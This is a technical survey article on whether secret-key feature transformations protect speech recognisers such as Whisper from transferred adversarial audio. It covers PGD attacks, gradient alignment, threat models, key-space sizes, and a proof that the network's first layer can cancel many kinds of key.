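# Secret-key input transformations as a defence against transferable adversarial audio in speech recognition

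## How speech recognisers process audio and how attacks transfer between them

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Most current recognisers are neural networks and, like other neural networks, can be fooled by small, deliberately computed changes to their input. An attacker can add noise to a recording that makes the recogniser transcribe the wrong words, while a human listener still hears the original sentence. Researchers call such a recording an adversarial example. Computing one normally requires access to a network's internals, so the attacker works on a recogniser they own, called the surrogate model. Sometimes the recording also fools a second recogniser whose internals the attacker has never seen, which is called transfer.

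Secret-key input transformations are a proposed defence against transferred attacks. The defender draws a random key and uses it to scramble the acoustic features (the numbers the recogniser computes from the sound), both in training and in use. The defender hopes that noise computed without the key will not work on the scrambled system. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how sound reaches the network and why attacks transfer.

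### From waveform to text

A digital recording stores sound as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements called samples. Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 samples per second. A single sample carries almost no information about speech. Vowels differ in how their energy is distributed across frequencies, so most recognisers begin by computing that distribution.

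Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how Whisper does it. The program cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), each starting 10 milliseconds after the one before. For every window it computes a Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency; the whole series of transforms is the short-time Fourier transform. It then adds up the energy in 80 overlapping bands. These bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, because human hearing separates low pitches more finely. A common formula for the spacing is

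$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right),$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz and $m$ the position on the "mel" scale. Under this formula the range from 0 to 4,000 Hz takes up about three quarters of the scale, and the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz only the last quarter. Finally the program takes the logarithm of each band's energy, since perceived loudness also grows much more slowly than physical intensity. The result is the log-mel spectrogram, a grid with 80 rows and 100 columns per second of sound. Later versions of Whisper use 128 rows, as *DiCoW* (2025), an adaptation of Whisper to a chosen speaker, notes.

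Many older recognisers also apply a discrete cosine transform to each column of the grid. This rewrites the column as a sum of smooth waves, and the recogniser keeps the coefficients of the few waves that carry most of the information. These are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, still described MFCCs as the most common features.

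Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments of 3,000 columns each. Two convolution layers halve the number of columns, and a Transformer encoder turns each remaining column into a vector that depends on the whole segment. A decoder then writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the encoded audio and the tokens already written.

The wav2vec 2.0 model (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes the waveform itself as input, after a simple normalisation, rather than a spectrogram. Seven blocks of convolutions with learned weights convert the waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. The time resolution is therefore similar to Whisper's, although nobody specified the frequency bands. A Transformer then processes the vectors, and the network gives each letter a probability at every time step. The training method,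 connectionist temporal classification (CTC), allows repeated letters and blanks. A decoding program merges the repeats and drops the blanks, so that "ll-o-ckk" becomes "lock".

A defence that scrambles features can operate on Whisper's fixed, hand-designed grid, but in wav2vec 2.0 it would have to alter the waveform or the learned vectors.

The spectrogram is not much of an obstacle to an attacker, because each step in computing it has a usable derivative. A program can therefore calculate how changing any one audio sample affects the final output. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) rebuilt one recogniser's feature computation for this purpose, then attacked the recogniser through the waveform.

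### Counting errors

Researchers score recognisers by word error rate (WER). If $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of deleted words, $I$ the number of inserted words and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript, then

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose the speaker says "please lock the front door" and the recogniser writes "please unlock the door". The transcript has one substitution ("unlock" for "lock") and one deletion ("front"), so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. Now suppose it writes "thank you for watching this video see you soon". None of the nine words matches, so five count as substitutions and four as insertions, and the WER is 9/5, or 180%.

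Error rates above 100% are common for attacked recognisers. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on fine-tuned recognisers, traced many of these rates to Whisper's decoder, which under attack can repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the sound. CTC models such as wav2vec 2.0 more often lose words or break them into fragments.

WER counts transcribing "lock" as "unlock" the same as a harmless slip, and it also counts differences in spelling and format as errors. Radford and colleagues standardise the text before scoring, and on several datasets this alone cut Whisper's WER by as much as half. Small differences between WERs from different papers therefore mean little.

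### Computing an adversarial example

Training a network means lowering its loss, $\ell(x, y)$, a number that measures how badly the network's output for the waveform $x$ fits the correct transcript $y$. Training changes the weights and leaves the recordings alone. An attack does the reverse: it holds the weights still and changes the recording so that the loss rises. Formally, the attacker looks for

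$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y).$$

Here $x'$ is a candidate recording, $\|x' - x\|_p$ is the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker permits. The size is the largest change to any single sample when $p = \infty$, and the Euclidean length of the change when $p = 2$.

No formula solves this problem exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss, despite its name:

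$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x_t, y)\right)\right), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ contains one number per sample, the rate at which the loss rises as that sample's value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every sample moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then keeps each sample within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The index $t$ counts the rounds. A single round with $\alpha = \epsilon$ is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method.

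Żelasko and colleagues compared the single-step attack with PGD on 100 utterances. With each sample changed by at most 0.01, the single step raised the WER of DeepSpeech 2, an older recogniser, from 10.9% to 77.9%, and seven rounds of PGD raised it to 97.5%. On Espresso, a newer recogniser, PGD was unexpectedly the weaker attack (22.6% against 65.3%). It became the stronger one when they retrained Espresso without label smoothing, a common training technique that softens the correct answers. A low error rate under one attack can therefore reflect a poor match between attack and model, which is a reason for caution about any defence tested against only one attack. Nafez and colleagues run 50 rounds, carry over momentum from earlier gradients, and halve the step whenever the loss stalls.

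### How loud the noise may be

Audio researchers often state the limit as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $P$ is average power, the mean of the squared samples. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 dB. Solving for the ratio gives $10^{27/10} = 10^{2.7} \approx 501$, so the speech must have about 500 times the power of the added noise. Amplitude goes with the square root of power, and $\sqrt{501} \approx 22.4$; the noise therefore has at most about 4.5% of the speech's typical amplitude.

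In PGD, this limit becomes a bound on the change to each sample, $\epsilon = \sqrt{P_{\text{signal}}/10^{2.7}}$. For a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0045. The signal-to-noise ratio is exactly 27 dB if every sample changes by the full $\epsilon$, and higher if any sample changes by less.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a limit of 17 dB allows ten times as much noise power as a limit of 27 dB. Noise can still be audible at 27 dB because the ratio is an average over the recording, and steady noise stands out in the pauses between words. Nafez and colleagues computed standard quality scores for about four hours of their attacked recordings and found that the speech was almost perfectly intelligible, with a faint hiss that a listener might notice in the pauses.

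### Goals and access

PGD as written above is an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong transcript. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the transcript. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, an untargeted attack on a recording of the word "lock" succeeds if the recogniser outputs anything else, whereas a targeted attack might require "open". To make PGD targeted, the attacker replaces $y$ in the formula with the chosen transcript and moves down the gradient instead of up. Targeted attacks are harder, especially when the chosen words sound unlike the real ones, so "clock" is an easier target than "open".

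Targeted and untargeted attacks need different measures of success. Żelasko and colleagues measure an attacked recording's word error rate against the true transcript, where a high value means damage, and separately against the attacker's transcript, where a low value means the output is close to what the attacker wanted. An attack can produce none of its chosen sentence and still make the transcript useless, so a defence that blocks targeted attacks may not stop untargeted ones. Nafez and colleagues mention that untargeted attacks can be used to evade transcription, content moderation, keyword search and audit logs.

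Attackers also differ in how much they know about the recogniser. A white-box attacker has the complete recogniser, including its weights, and can run PGD on it directly. A black-box attacker does not, but researchers disagree about how much else such an attacker knows. Abdullah and colleagues allow knowledge of the task only, for instance that the system transcribes English, and use "grey-box" for partial knowledge of the components. Nafez and colleagues call their target a black box even though the attacker has the public model from which it was derived. Only some black-box attackers may query the target and study its outputs. It is therefore hard to judge from the label alone how strong an attacker a defence has faced.

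### Why attacks transfer

A black-box attacker who sends no queries depends entirely on transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a simple account of when transfer should work. Here $g$ is the gradient of the target's loss at the original recording, and $\hat{g}$ is the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A small change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by approximately $\delta^{\top} g$, which is the change in each sample times the slope for that sample, summed over all samples.

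The attacker cannot see $g$. Under a Euclidean limit $\epsilon$, the best they can do is to move along the surrogate's gradient, with $\delta = \epsilon \hat{g} / \|\hat{g}\|_2$. Substituting this gives the damage to the target:

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \epsilon \, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would move along $g$ itself and achieve $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. So $\cos\theta$ is the share of the white-box damage that transfers. If it is 0.3, the attack keeps 30% of its effect on the loss. If the gradients are perpendicular, nothing transfers to first order, and if the cosine is negative the noise slightly helps the target.

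PGD uses the sign of the gradient at each audio sample, so the share of the white-box effect that transfers is calculated slightly differently. If the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign on samples that make up 60% of the target's total gradient magnitude, and the wrong sign on the remaining 40%, a single sign step keeps 60 − 40 = 20% of the white-box effect.

Such shares are far larger than chance alone would give. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/400. The gradients of separately trained recognisers can align better than this because the recognisers learn the same task from similar speech and often compute the same features. By the chain rule, $g = J^{\top} h$, where $h$ is the gradient with respect to the features and the matrix $J$ describes how the features respond to the waveform.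 Two recognisers with identical log-mel front ends share $J$, so their gradients can differ only through $h$.

Transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|_2$, as well as on the angle. This factor is the same for every surrogate, so a target with steep gradients is more vulnerable to attacks from all of them. Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks tend to transfer better from simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates, since their loss varies less from one training set to the next.

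Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, but not speech. Nafez and colleagues apply the same linear approximation to speech, arguing that noise at 27 dB is small enough for it to hold. The approximation seems plausible for explaining general trends, but it is weaker for predicting what happens to a particular recording, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every round and word errors do not rise in proportion to the loss.

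### What this means for a private model

Few organisations train a speech recogniser from scratch. Many download a public model such as Whisper, fine-tune it (continue its training on their own recordings, often in a language with little data) and keep the resulting weights secret. Nafez and colleagues argue that these organisations are wrong to rely on that secrecy for protection. An attacker can download the same public model, use it to compute the noise and send the finished recording to the private system. The attacker makes no earlier queries that the organisation could notice or limit, and the organisation cannot recall the public model.

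A fine-tuned model starts from the public model's weights, so the two models' gradients should stay fairly well aligned. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks transfer between such models at close to white-box strength. Transfer between models with different designs can be almost absent. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) documents this for attacks developed on CTC models and tested on Whisper.

The owner of a private model can try to reduce two quantities in the formula for $\Delta\ell$, the size of the target's gradient and $\cos\theta$. Adversarial training, which adds attacked recordings to the training data, mainly reduces the gradient's size. In the experiments of Nafez and colleagues, its standard form raised the average WER on clean speech from 16.4% to 20.3%, and for one Whisper model it made each pass through the data about seven times slower. A secret key is meant to reduce $\cos\theta$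 by making the private model differ from any model the attacker can build.

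## How a secret-key defence is built and which attackers it assumes

Most defences against adversarial examples leave the attacker and the defender equally well informed, since anyone who reads about the defence can rebuild it. To give the defender an advantage, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018, *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*) shuffled the pixels of every image in an order that only the defender knew, and trained a classifier on the shuffled images. The same scheme can be applied to speech by shuffling acoustic features instead of pixels, although most published proposals still concern images.

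### Building a keyed recogniser

The defender first draws a secret key $k$, a long random number. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) uses the key as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, a program that always produces the same long, random-looking sequence from the same seed. The sequence determines a transformation $T_k$, which in speech recognition could be a particular order of the 80 mel bands. The defender needs to store only the key, because the program can rebuild $T_k$ from it.

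Next the defender trains the recogniser on transformed features, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a public model:

$$\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\left(f_\theta(T_k\,\phi(x_i)),\, y_i\right).$$

Here $\phi$ computes the log-mel spectrogram of recording $x_i$, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\ell$ compares its output with the correct transcript $y_i$. To transcribe a new recording $x$, the system computes $f_{\theta_k}(T_k\,\phi(x))$ with the same $T_k$. Users send ordinary audio and never see the key. Reordering the 80 numbers in each spectrogram column takes almost no time, so nearly all of the defence's computation is in training.

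$T_k$ stays the same for every recording until the defender changes the key. A defence that draws a new random transformation for each input needs a network that works with every transformation it might draw. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, argue that such a network can only perform well on average, whereas a keyed network can specialise in one transformation.

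In speech research, secret-key transformations come mainly from work on privacy. Niwa, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *Speech privacy-preserving methods using secret key for convolutional neural network models*, scramble a user's speech before it goes to an untrusted cloud server. A matching change to the weights of the recogniser's first layer cancels the scrambling exactly, without retraining, so the word error rate with the right key is 4.4%, the same as without scrambling. The user holds the key in this scheme, whereas in a defence against adversarial audio the server normally holds it, and the key is meant to protect the recogniser rather than the user's privacy.

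### Types of transformation

Consider one column of a spectrogram with only four bands, with values (5, 2, −1, 4).

A permutation changes the order of the bands. If the key gives the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the column becomes (−1, 5, 4, 2). Permuting a whole image separates neighbouring pixels, which classifiers of natural images rely on. AprilPyone and Kiya therefore shuffle pixels only within small blocks. Niwa and colleagues do the same with a log-mel spectrogram, in patches of three bands by three time steps.

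Sign flipping multiplies a secret selection of the values by −1. With the signs +, −, −, +, the column becomes (5, −2, 1, 4).

A random orthogonal matrix mixes the bands. A matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $Q^\top Q = I$, which means that it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. For the first two bands, one such matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 \\ 5.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

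Both new values depend on both old ones, and the squared length remains 29. To generate a larger matrix, Niwa and colleagues fill a square matrix with normally distributed random numbers and extract its orthogonal part using QR decomposition. Permutations and sign flips are special cases in which each row and column of the matrix has a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

The defender can also shuffle blocks of time. Six columns in blocks of two, (1 2)(3 4)(5 6), might become (5 6)(1 2)(3 4). The recogniser then has to wait for the whole shuffled span before it can start, so shuffling over three seconds delays live captions by up to three seconds. CTC recognisers also write letters in the order of the time steps, so shuffling long blocks would put the words in the wrong order unless the network learned to restore the original order.

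A defence can keep a secret subset of the features and discard the rest. If the key selects bands 1, 3 and 4, the column becomes (5, −1, 4). This idea comes from the detection of manipulated photographs. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) applies it to hand-designed features, and *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) applies it to features that a neural network computes.

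A secret filterbank changes which frequencies are grouped into each band. Suppose the Fourier transform gives energies of 2, 6, 1, 3 and 4 at five neighbouring frequencies. A standard filterbank that groups the first two and the last three gives band energies of 8 and 8, while a keyed one that groups the first three and the last two gives 9 and 7. The base-10 logarithms are 0.90 and 0.90 for the standard filterbank, and 0.95 and 0.85 for the keyed one. Nobody can compute the keyed values from the standard ones, because the sums merge the frequencies. Permutations, sign flips and rotations, by contrast, keep all the information in the standard features, and anyone with the key can undo them.

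AprilPyone and Kiya also replace pixel values at half of the positions in each block, using a secret lookup table that an encryption algorithm generates. A speech version would have to round the features first, because log-mel values are continuous, whereas a pixel has only 256 possible values.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Taran and colleagues started from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing a design is much harder than replacing a key. A defender who follows the principle can publish the method, the network architecture and the training program.

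In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that a defender may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Their example of a defence that fails the second condition adds one fixed random vector to a network's output. An attacker could recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed output.

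Keyed recognisers satisfy the first condition only partly. Generating a new cryptographic key takes a fraction of a second, but a new $T_k$ requires retraining the recogniser. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuned model, but it is a serious expense for a large model or for a company with thousands of devices.

Whether an attacker can extract the key depends on what the attacker can observe. Taran and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the data between the transformation and the network, and concede that an attacker who did could easily discover the key. If the key permutes 80 mel bands, for example, that attacker could play one tone per band, note where the energy appears, and recover the full order after 80 tones. AprilPyone and Kiya make the stronger assumption that the key stays secret even if someone steals the trained weights. They state that nobody can extract the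 key from the model. A defender would need to demonstrate this for each transformation, because the network learned its weights from data in the secret order.

### One key, many keys and voting

The simplest arrangement is one key per model, which is enough for a company that runs a single recogniser on its own servers. But if the company sells the same recogniser in a million speakers, they all share a key, so an attacker can buy one speaker and develop attacks that work on the others.

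In *Sitatapatra* (2019), Shumailov, Gao and colleagues describe this problem for security cameras. An attacker cannot experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but may be able to buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network. They therefore give each device a different key, though the key acts inside the network rather than on its input. They also report that the owner can usually trace a transferred attack to the device on which the attacker developed it. Taran and colleagues likewise imagine a separate key for each self-driving car, and acknowledge that this makes training more complex. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) pursues the same aim by giving each user a different copy of a model.

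Operating systems have used this kind of diversity since the early 2000s. An attacker who exploits a memory bug often needs the address of a particular piece of code. Address-space layout randomisation places code and data at random addresses, so an exploit that works on one machine jumps to the wrong place on another.

The analogy with recognisers is imperfect. An exploit with the wrong address usually fails completely and crashes the program, which may alert the owner. Adversarial noise keeps some of its effect whenever the surrogate's gradient partly aligns with the target's, and a failed attempt produces an ordinary transcript that nobody has a reason to investigate.

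A defender can also run several keyed models on the same input and combine their answers. A 2019 system by Taran and colleagues adds up the class probabilities from several classifiers with different keys, and *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) also combines keyed image models. The defender can train each model separately, but the attacker has to find one change that misleads enough of them at once. For speech, the system would first have to align the transcripts word by word, then take a majority vote on each word. If two models transcribe a word as "lock" and one as "unlock", the result is "lock". Running five recognisers takes about five times as much computation as running one, which matters more for a large speech model than for the small image classifiers in these papers.

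### Attackers in order of strength

A defence can only be judged against a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within the defence's threat model. If a defender claims protection against noise at 27 dB, a successful attack at 17 dB is useful to know about but does not refute the claim. The table ranks attackers by what they have, from weakest to strongest.

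| Attacker | What the attacker has | What the defender promises | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method-unaware | An ordinary surrogate, such as a public model | Attacks on ordinary recognisers rarely transfer to the keyed one | They transfer about as well as to a retrained recogniser without a key |
| Method-aware, with similar training data | The full method and surrogates trained under the attacker's own keys | Attacks computed under other keys rarely transfer | A recording computed under other keys works under the secret one |
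| Method-aware, with query access | All of the above, plus the target's transcripts of chosen recordings | Queries reveal neither the key nor how to improve an attack | The attacker finds a working recording within the number of queries the service allows |
| Holder of the key or a device | Everything about one keyed recogniser | Nothing for that recogniser; with separate keys, safety for the others | A recording computed on one device works on another |

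The comparison in the first row must account for retraining, because a keyed recogniser is also a retrained one, and retraining alone can reduce transfer. The seed baseline measures this effect as the rate of transfer between two models that differ only in their random starting weights. Suppose an attack raises the WER of a retrained recogniser without a key from 10% to 60%, and that of a keyed recogniser from 10% to 55%. The keyed recogniser's WER is then 45 points below 100%, but the key accounts for only 5 of those points. A defender who compared the keyed model only with the surrogate itself would attribute the effect of retraining to the key.

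Carlini and colleagues call protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying that attacker alone. That is the right standard for a claim of security. A recogniser's owner may still get some practical benefit until attackers learn of the defence, since an attacker who mass-produces recordings against public models may never learn that a particular company uses a key.

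A method-aware attacker can imitate the defender. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses the term "translucent-box" for an attacker who knows the whole training process and runs it to produce surrogates. AprilPyone and Kiya test several strategies of this kind: guessing one key, training a substitute model under the attacker's own key, and adding up the gradients for 30 different keys at each step of PGD. In the notation above, an attacker who has trained a surrogate for each of $n$ keys would follow the direction

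$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, \ell\left(f_{\theta_{k_j}}(T_{k_j}\,\phi(x)),\, y\right).$$

This favours noise that works under many keys, which the attacker hopes will also work under the secret one. The attacker needs speech similar to the defender's training data, which is easy to obtain for English but harder if the defender trained on a private archive of medical dictation.

Threat models differ most in the query access they allow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke a series of published defences, argues that any compelling threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. Taran and colleagues let the attacker see the classifier's output for any input. AprilPyone and Kiya assume an attacker who can query the model only with a wrong key and never sees an output under the right one. This assumption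 could hold where each user has to supply a key, but not for a public transcription service, which applies the key itself and returns the text to anyone who uploads a recording.

The restriction matters because an attacker with queries can improve a recording by trial and error without learning the key. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), which proposes a keyed defence for images, reports that earlier keyed defences are not robust to Square Attack, which repeatedly changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help. Attackers have defeated address-space layout randomisation in a similar way, by probing a server repeatedly and watching which attempts crash it.

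The defence does not protect against an attacker who holds both the key and the weights. All the transformations above except the lookup table have usable derivatives, so the attacker can run PGD through them as easily as through the spectrogram. Taran and colleagues exclude this attacker, arguing that no secure algorithm works without a secret. If the recogniser runs on a company's server, the exclusion covers insiders and thieves. But if it runs on a consumer device, the exclusion covers every customer who can read the device's memory, and other users are protected only if each device has its own key.

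### How many keys there are

Recognisers that use MFCCs often keep 13 coefficients per column, which can be ordered in 13! = 6,227,020,800 ways, or about $2^{32.5}$. The 80 mel bands can be ordered in 80! ways, about $7 \times 10^{118}$ or $2^{395}$. Flipping signs gives $2^{80}$ keys for 80 bands, and choosing 40 bands out of 80 gives about $2^{76.5}$. For comparison, modern ciphers commonly use 128-bit keys, of which there are $2^{128}$.

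The number of possible transformations is only an upper limit on how many an attacker must try. If the program generates the order from a 32-bit seed, the attacker has at most $2^{32}$ seeds to try, about 4.3 billion, however many orders are possible. The same limit applies to random orthogonal matrices, although there are infinitely many of them.

With 13 coefficients, an attacker who has stolen the weights could try every order on a short recording and keep the one that yields sensible text. At 1,000 orders per second, this would take 72 days on one machine or under two hours on a thousand. With 80 bands, an exhaustive search is infeasible. Taran and colleagues argue the same for their 784-pixel images, and they are right about exhaustive search.

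But the attacker may not need the exact key. A good cipher produces gibberish if even one bit of the key is wrong, but when the key is an order of 80 bands, a guess with two bands swapped still puts the other 78 in the right place. AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledge that a close enough guess might fool the model, though they found such guesses hard to obtain.

Experiments by Niwa and colleagues show that the number of keys can matter little. In patches of three by three values, shuffling allows 9! = 362,880 keys, about 700 times the $2^9 = 512$ that sign flipping allows. Yet when they scrambled speech with a wrong key, the recogniser's WER rose from 4.4% to only 14.2% with shuffling, compared with 98.3% with sign flipping. Shuffling presumably did less damage because neighbouring values in a spectrogram are similar.

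An attacker may also succeed without estimating the key. Tanaka, Kiya and Shiota (2025), in *Voice Privacy Preservation with Multiple Random Orthogonal Secret Keys*, scrambled the waveform in blocks of ten samples with a random orthogonal matrix, then tested how well an eavesdropper could transcribe the result. An ordinary recogniser had a WER of 40.6%. They then fine-tuned a recogniser on speech scrambled with a new random key for every utterance. Without access to the secret key, this recogniser had a WER of 3.66%, compared with 1.76% for unscrambled speech. Using nine matrices in turn raised its WER only to 11.2%. The recogniser had evidently learned to use properties of the speech that stay the same under every key. The energy of each block is one such property, because orthogonal matrices preserve length.

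That experiment concerns eavesdropping, so it does not measure how well adversarial noise transfers. But an adversarial attacker has a similar opportunity, because the attacker only needs a recording that works, and the same recording may work under a great many keys. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which uses keys to protect a network's stored weights from tampering, counts more than $10^{89}$ permutations for a layer with 64 channels but does not claim cryptographic secrecy. For a keyed recogniser, the quantity to measure is how well the attacker's gradients align with the target's, and a large key space does not guarantee poor alignment.

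## Mathematical analysis: when a key changes what the recogniser computes

For some recognisers, a secret key does not change gradient alignment, however many keys there are. This is because the network's first layer can undo the transformation, so the usual training methods produce the same range of recognisers with or without a key. These are mathematical results, not measurements, and they hold only for certain networks and training methods.

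### How the first layer cancels the key

Suppose the key fixes an invertible matrix $A$, such as a permutation, a set of sign flips or a rotation. An ordinary recogniser starts by multiplying the features $\phi(x)$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adding constants $b$. It therefore computes $h(W\phi(x) + b)$, where $h$ stands for all the later layers. A keyed recogniser $g(A\,\phi(x))$ receives the scrambled features $A\,\phi(x)$ instead. If its first-layer weights are $WA^{-1}$, it computes

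$$h\left(WA^{-1}A\,\phi(x) + b\right) = h\left(W\phi(x) + b\right).$$

The two recognisers are the same function of the waveform, so they give the same transcript for every recording, including adversarial ones. Their gradients with respect to the audio samples are also identical, so $\cos\theta = 1$. This holds even if the spectrogram computation is nonlinear, because $A$ acts only after it.

Suppose four bands have feature values (1, 2, 3, 4) and a single unit has weights (2, −1, 0, 1). The unit's score is $2 - 2 + 0 + 4 = 4$. If the key puts the bands in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the features become (3, 1, 4, 2). With the weights reordered the same way, to (0, 2, 1, −1), the score is still $0 + 2 + 4 - 2 = 4$. If an attacker's noise changes the original features by (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), the score without the key rises by $0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4$. With the key, the change becomes (0, 0.1,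 0.1, −0.1), and the score again rises by $0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4$.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses the same identity for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The speech-privacy scheme of Niwa and colleagues also relies on it. They point out that noise in the original speech does not interfere with the cancellation, and that if noise harms the recogniser, the cause is the original model. They were discussing ordinary background noise, but the algebra is the same for adversarial noise.

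In an earlier version of that scheme, the owner can change the key without retraining (Niwa, Shiota and Kiya, 2023, *A privacy-preserving method using secret key for convolutional neural network-based speech classification*). This would spare a defender against adversarial audio most of the work of introducing a new key. However, it is possible only because the recogniser computes the same function before and after the change, so every recording that fooled the old system also fools the new one.

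### Noise before and after the transformation

The key would matter if the attacker had to add noise to the scrambled features. In the example, adding (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) to (3, 1, 4, 2) changes the score by $0 - 0.2 + 0 - 0.1 = -0.3$, so the noise lowers the score it was meant to raise. The average change over all 24 possible orders is an increase of only 0.05.

An attacker who plays a sound or uploads a file changes the audio before the keyed transformation is applied. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) describes an attack that places a 0.64-second adversarial snippet in front of the speech, and Whisper then calculates the log-mel spectrogram of the whole recording. A keyed system would scramble the snippet's features along with those of the speech, and its first layer would unscramble both. Only someone with access to the inside of the defender's software could add noise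 between the transformation and the network, and that person could also read the key.

In an experiment, a researcher who computes noise in a surrogate's features and adds it to the target's scrambled features will find that the key works very well, but against an attack that nobody outside the system can carry out.

### Training a keyed recogniser from scratch

A defender who trains with a key from the start learns the weights instead of setting them to $WA^{-1}$, so training could in principle produce a different function. Whether it does depends on how training treats the bands.

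If the correct score in the example is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error, −1, times the corresponding feature. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the ordinary weights to (2.01, −0.98, 0.03, 1.04). The keyed weights (0, 2, 1, −1) change to (0.03, 2.01, 1.04, −0.98), which are the same four numbers in the key's order. Every later step preserves this match, so two recognisers that begin as reordered copies of each other remain so and compute the same function throughout training.

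In practice the keyed recogniser starts from its own random weights, not a reordered copy of another recogniser's. But if the training program draws every first-layer weight independently from the same distribution, any set of weights is as likely as its reordered copy. Training with the key is therefore equivalent to training without it from another, equally likely random start.

The same reasoning covers rotations under plain gradient descent. If $G$ is the gradient for the ordinary weights $W$, the gradient for the keyed weights is $GA^\top$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the effective weights (those that act on the original features) by

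$$-\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

This equals the ordinary step $-\eta G$ only if $A^\top A = I$, that is, if $A$ is orthogonal. If $A$ doubled the values of one band, the effective weights for that band would change four times as fast, and the recogniser could come to rely on it more.

Machine-learning theorists worked out these symmetries for other purposes. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged, or their distribution if the method uses randomness. He states without proof that neural networks trained by backpropagation are an example, provided that the distribution of their starting weights is unchanged by rotation. Li and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks. The proof requires three things: a change of weights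 that cancels the transformation, a training step compatible with this change, and starting weights whose distribution the change does not alter. Only the first depends on the network being fully connected, so the proof extends to any network whose first layer mixes all the bands. The table gives sufficient conditions for each kind of key, following Li and colleagues.

| Key | Training method | First-layer starting weights | Penalty on large weights |
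|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Gradient descent or Adam | Independent draws from one distribution | Any $\ell_p$ norm |
| Sign flips | Gradient descent or Adam | Symmetric around zero | Any $\ell_p$ norm |
| Rotation | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero | $\ell_2$ norm (sum of squares) |
| Any invertible matrix | Newton's method | All zero | None |

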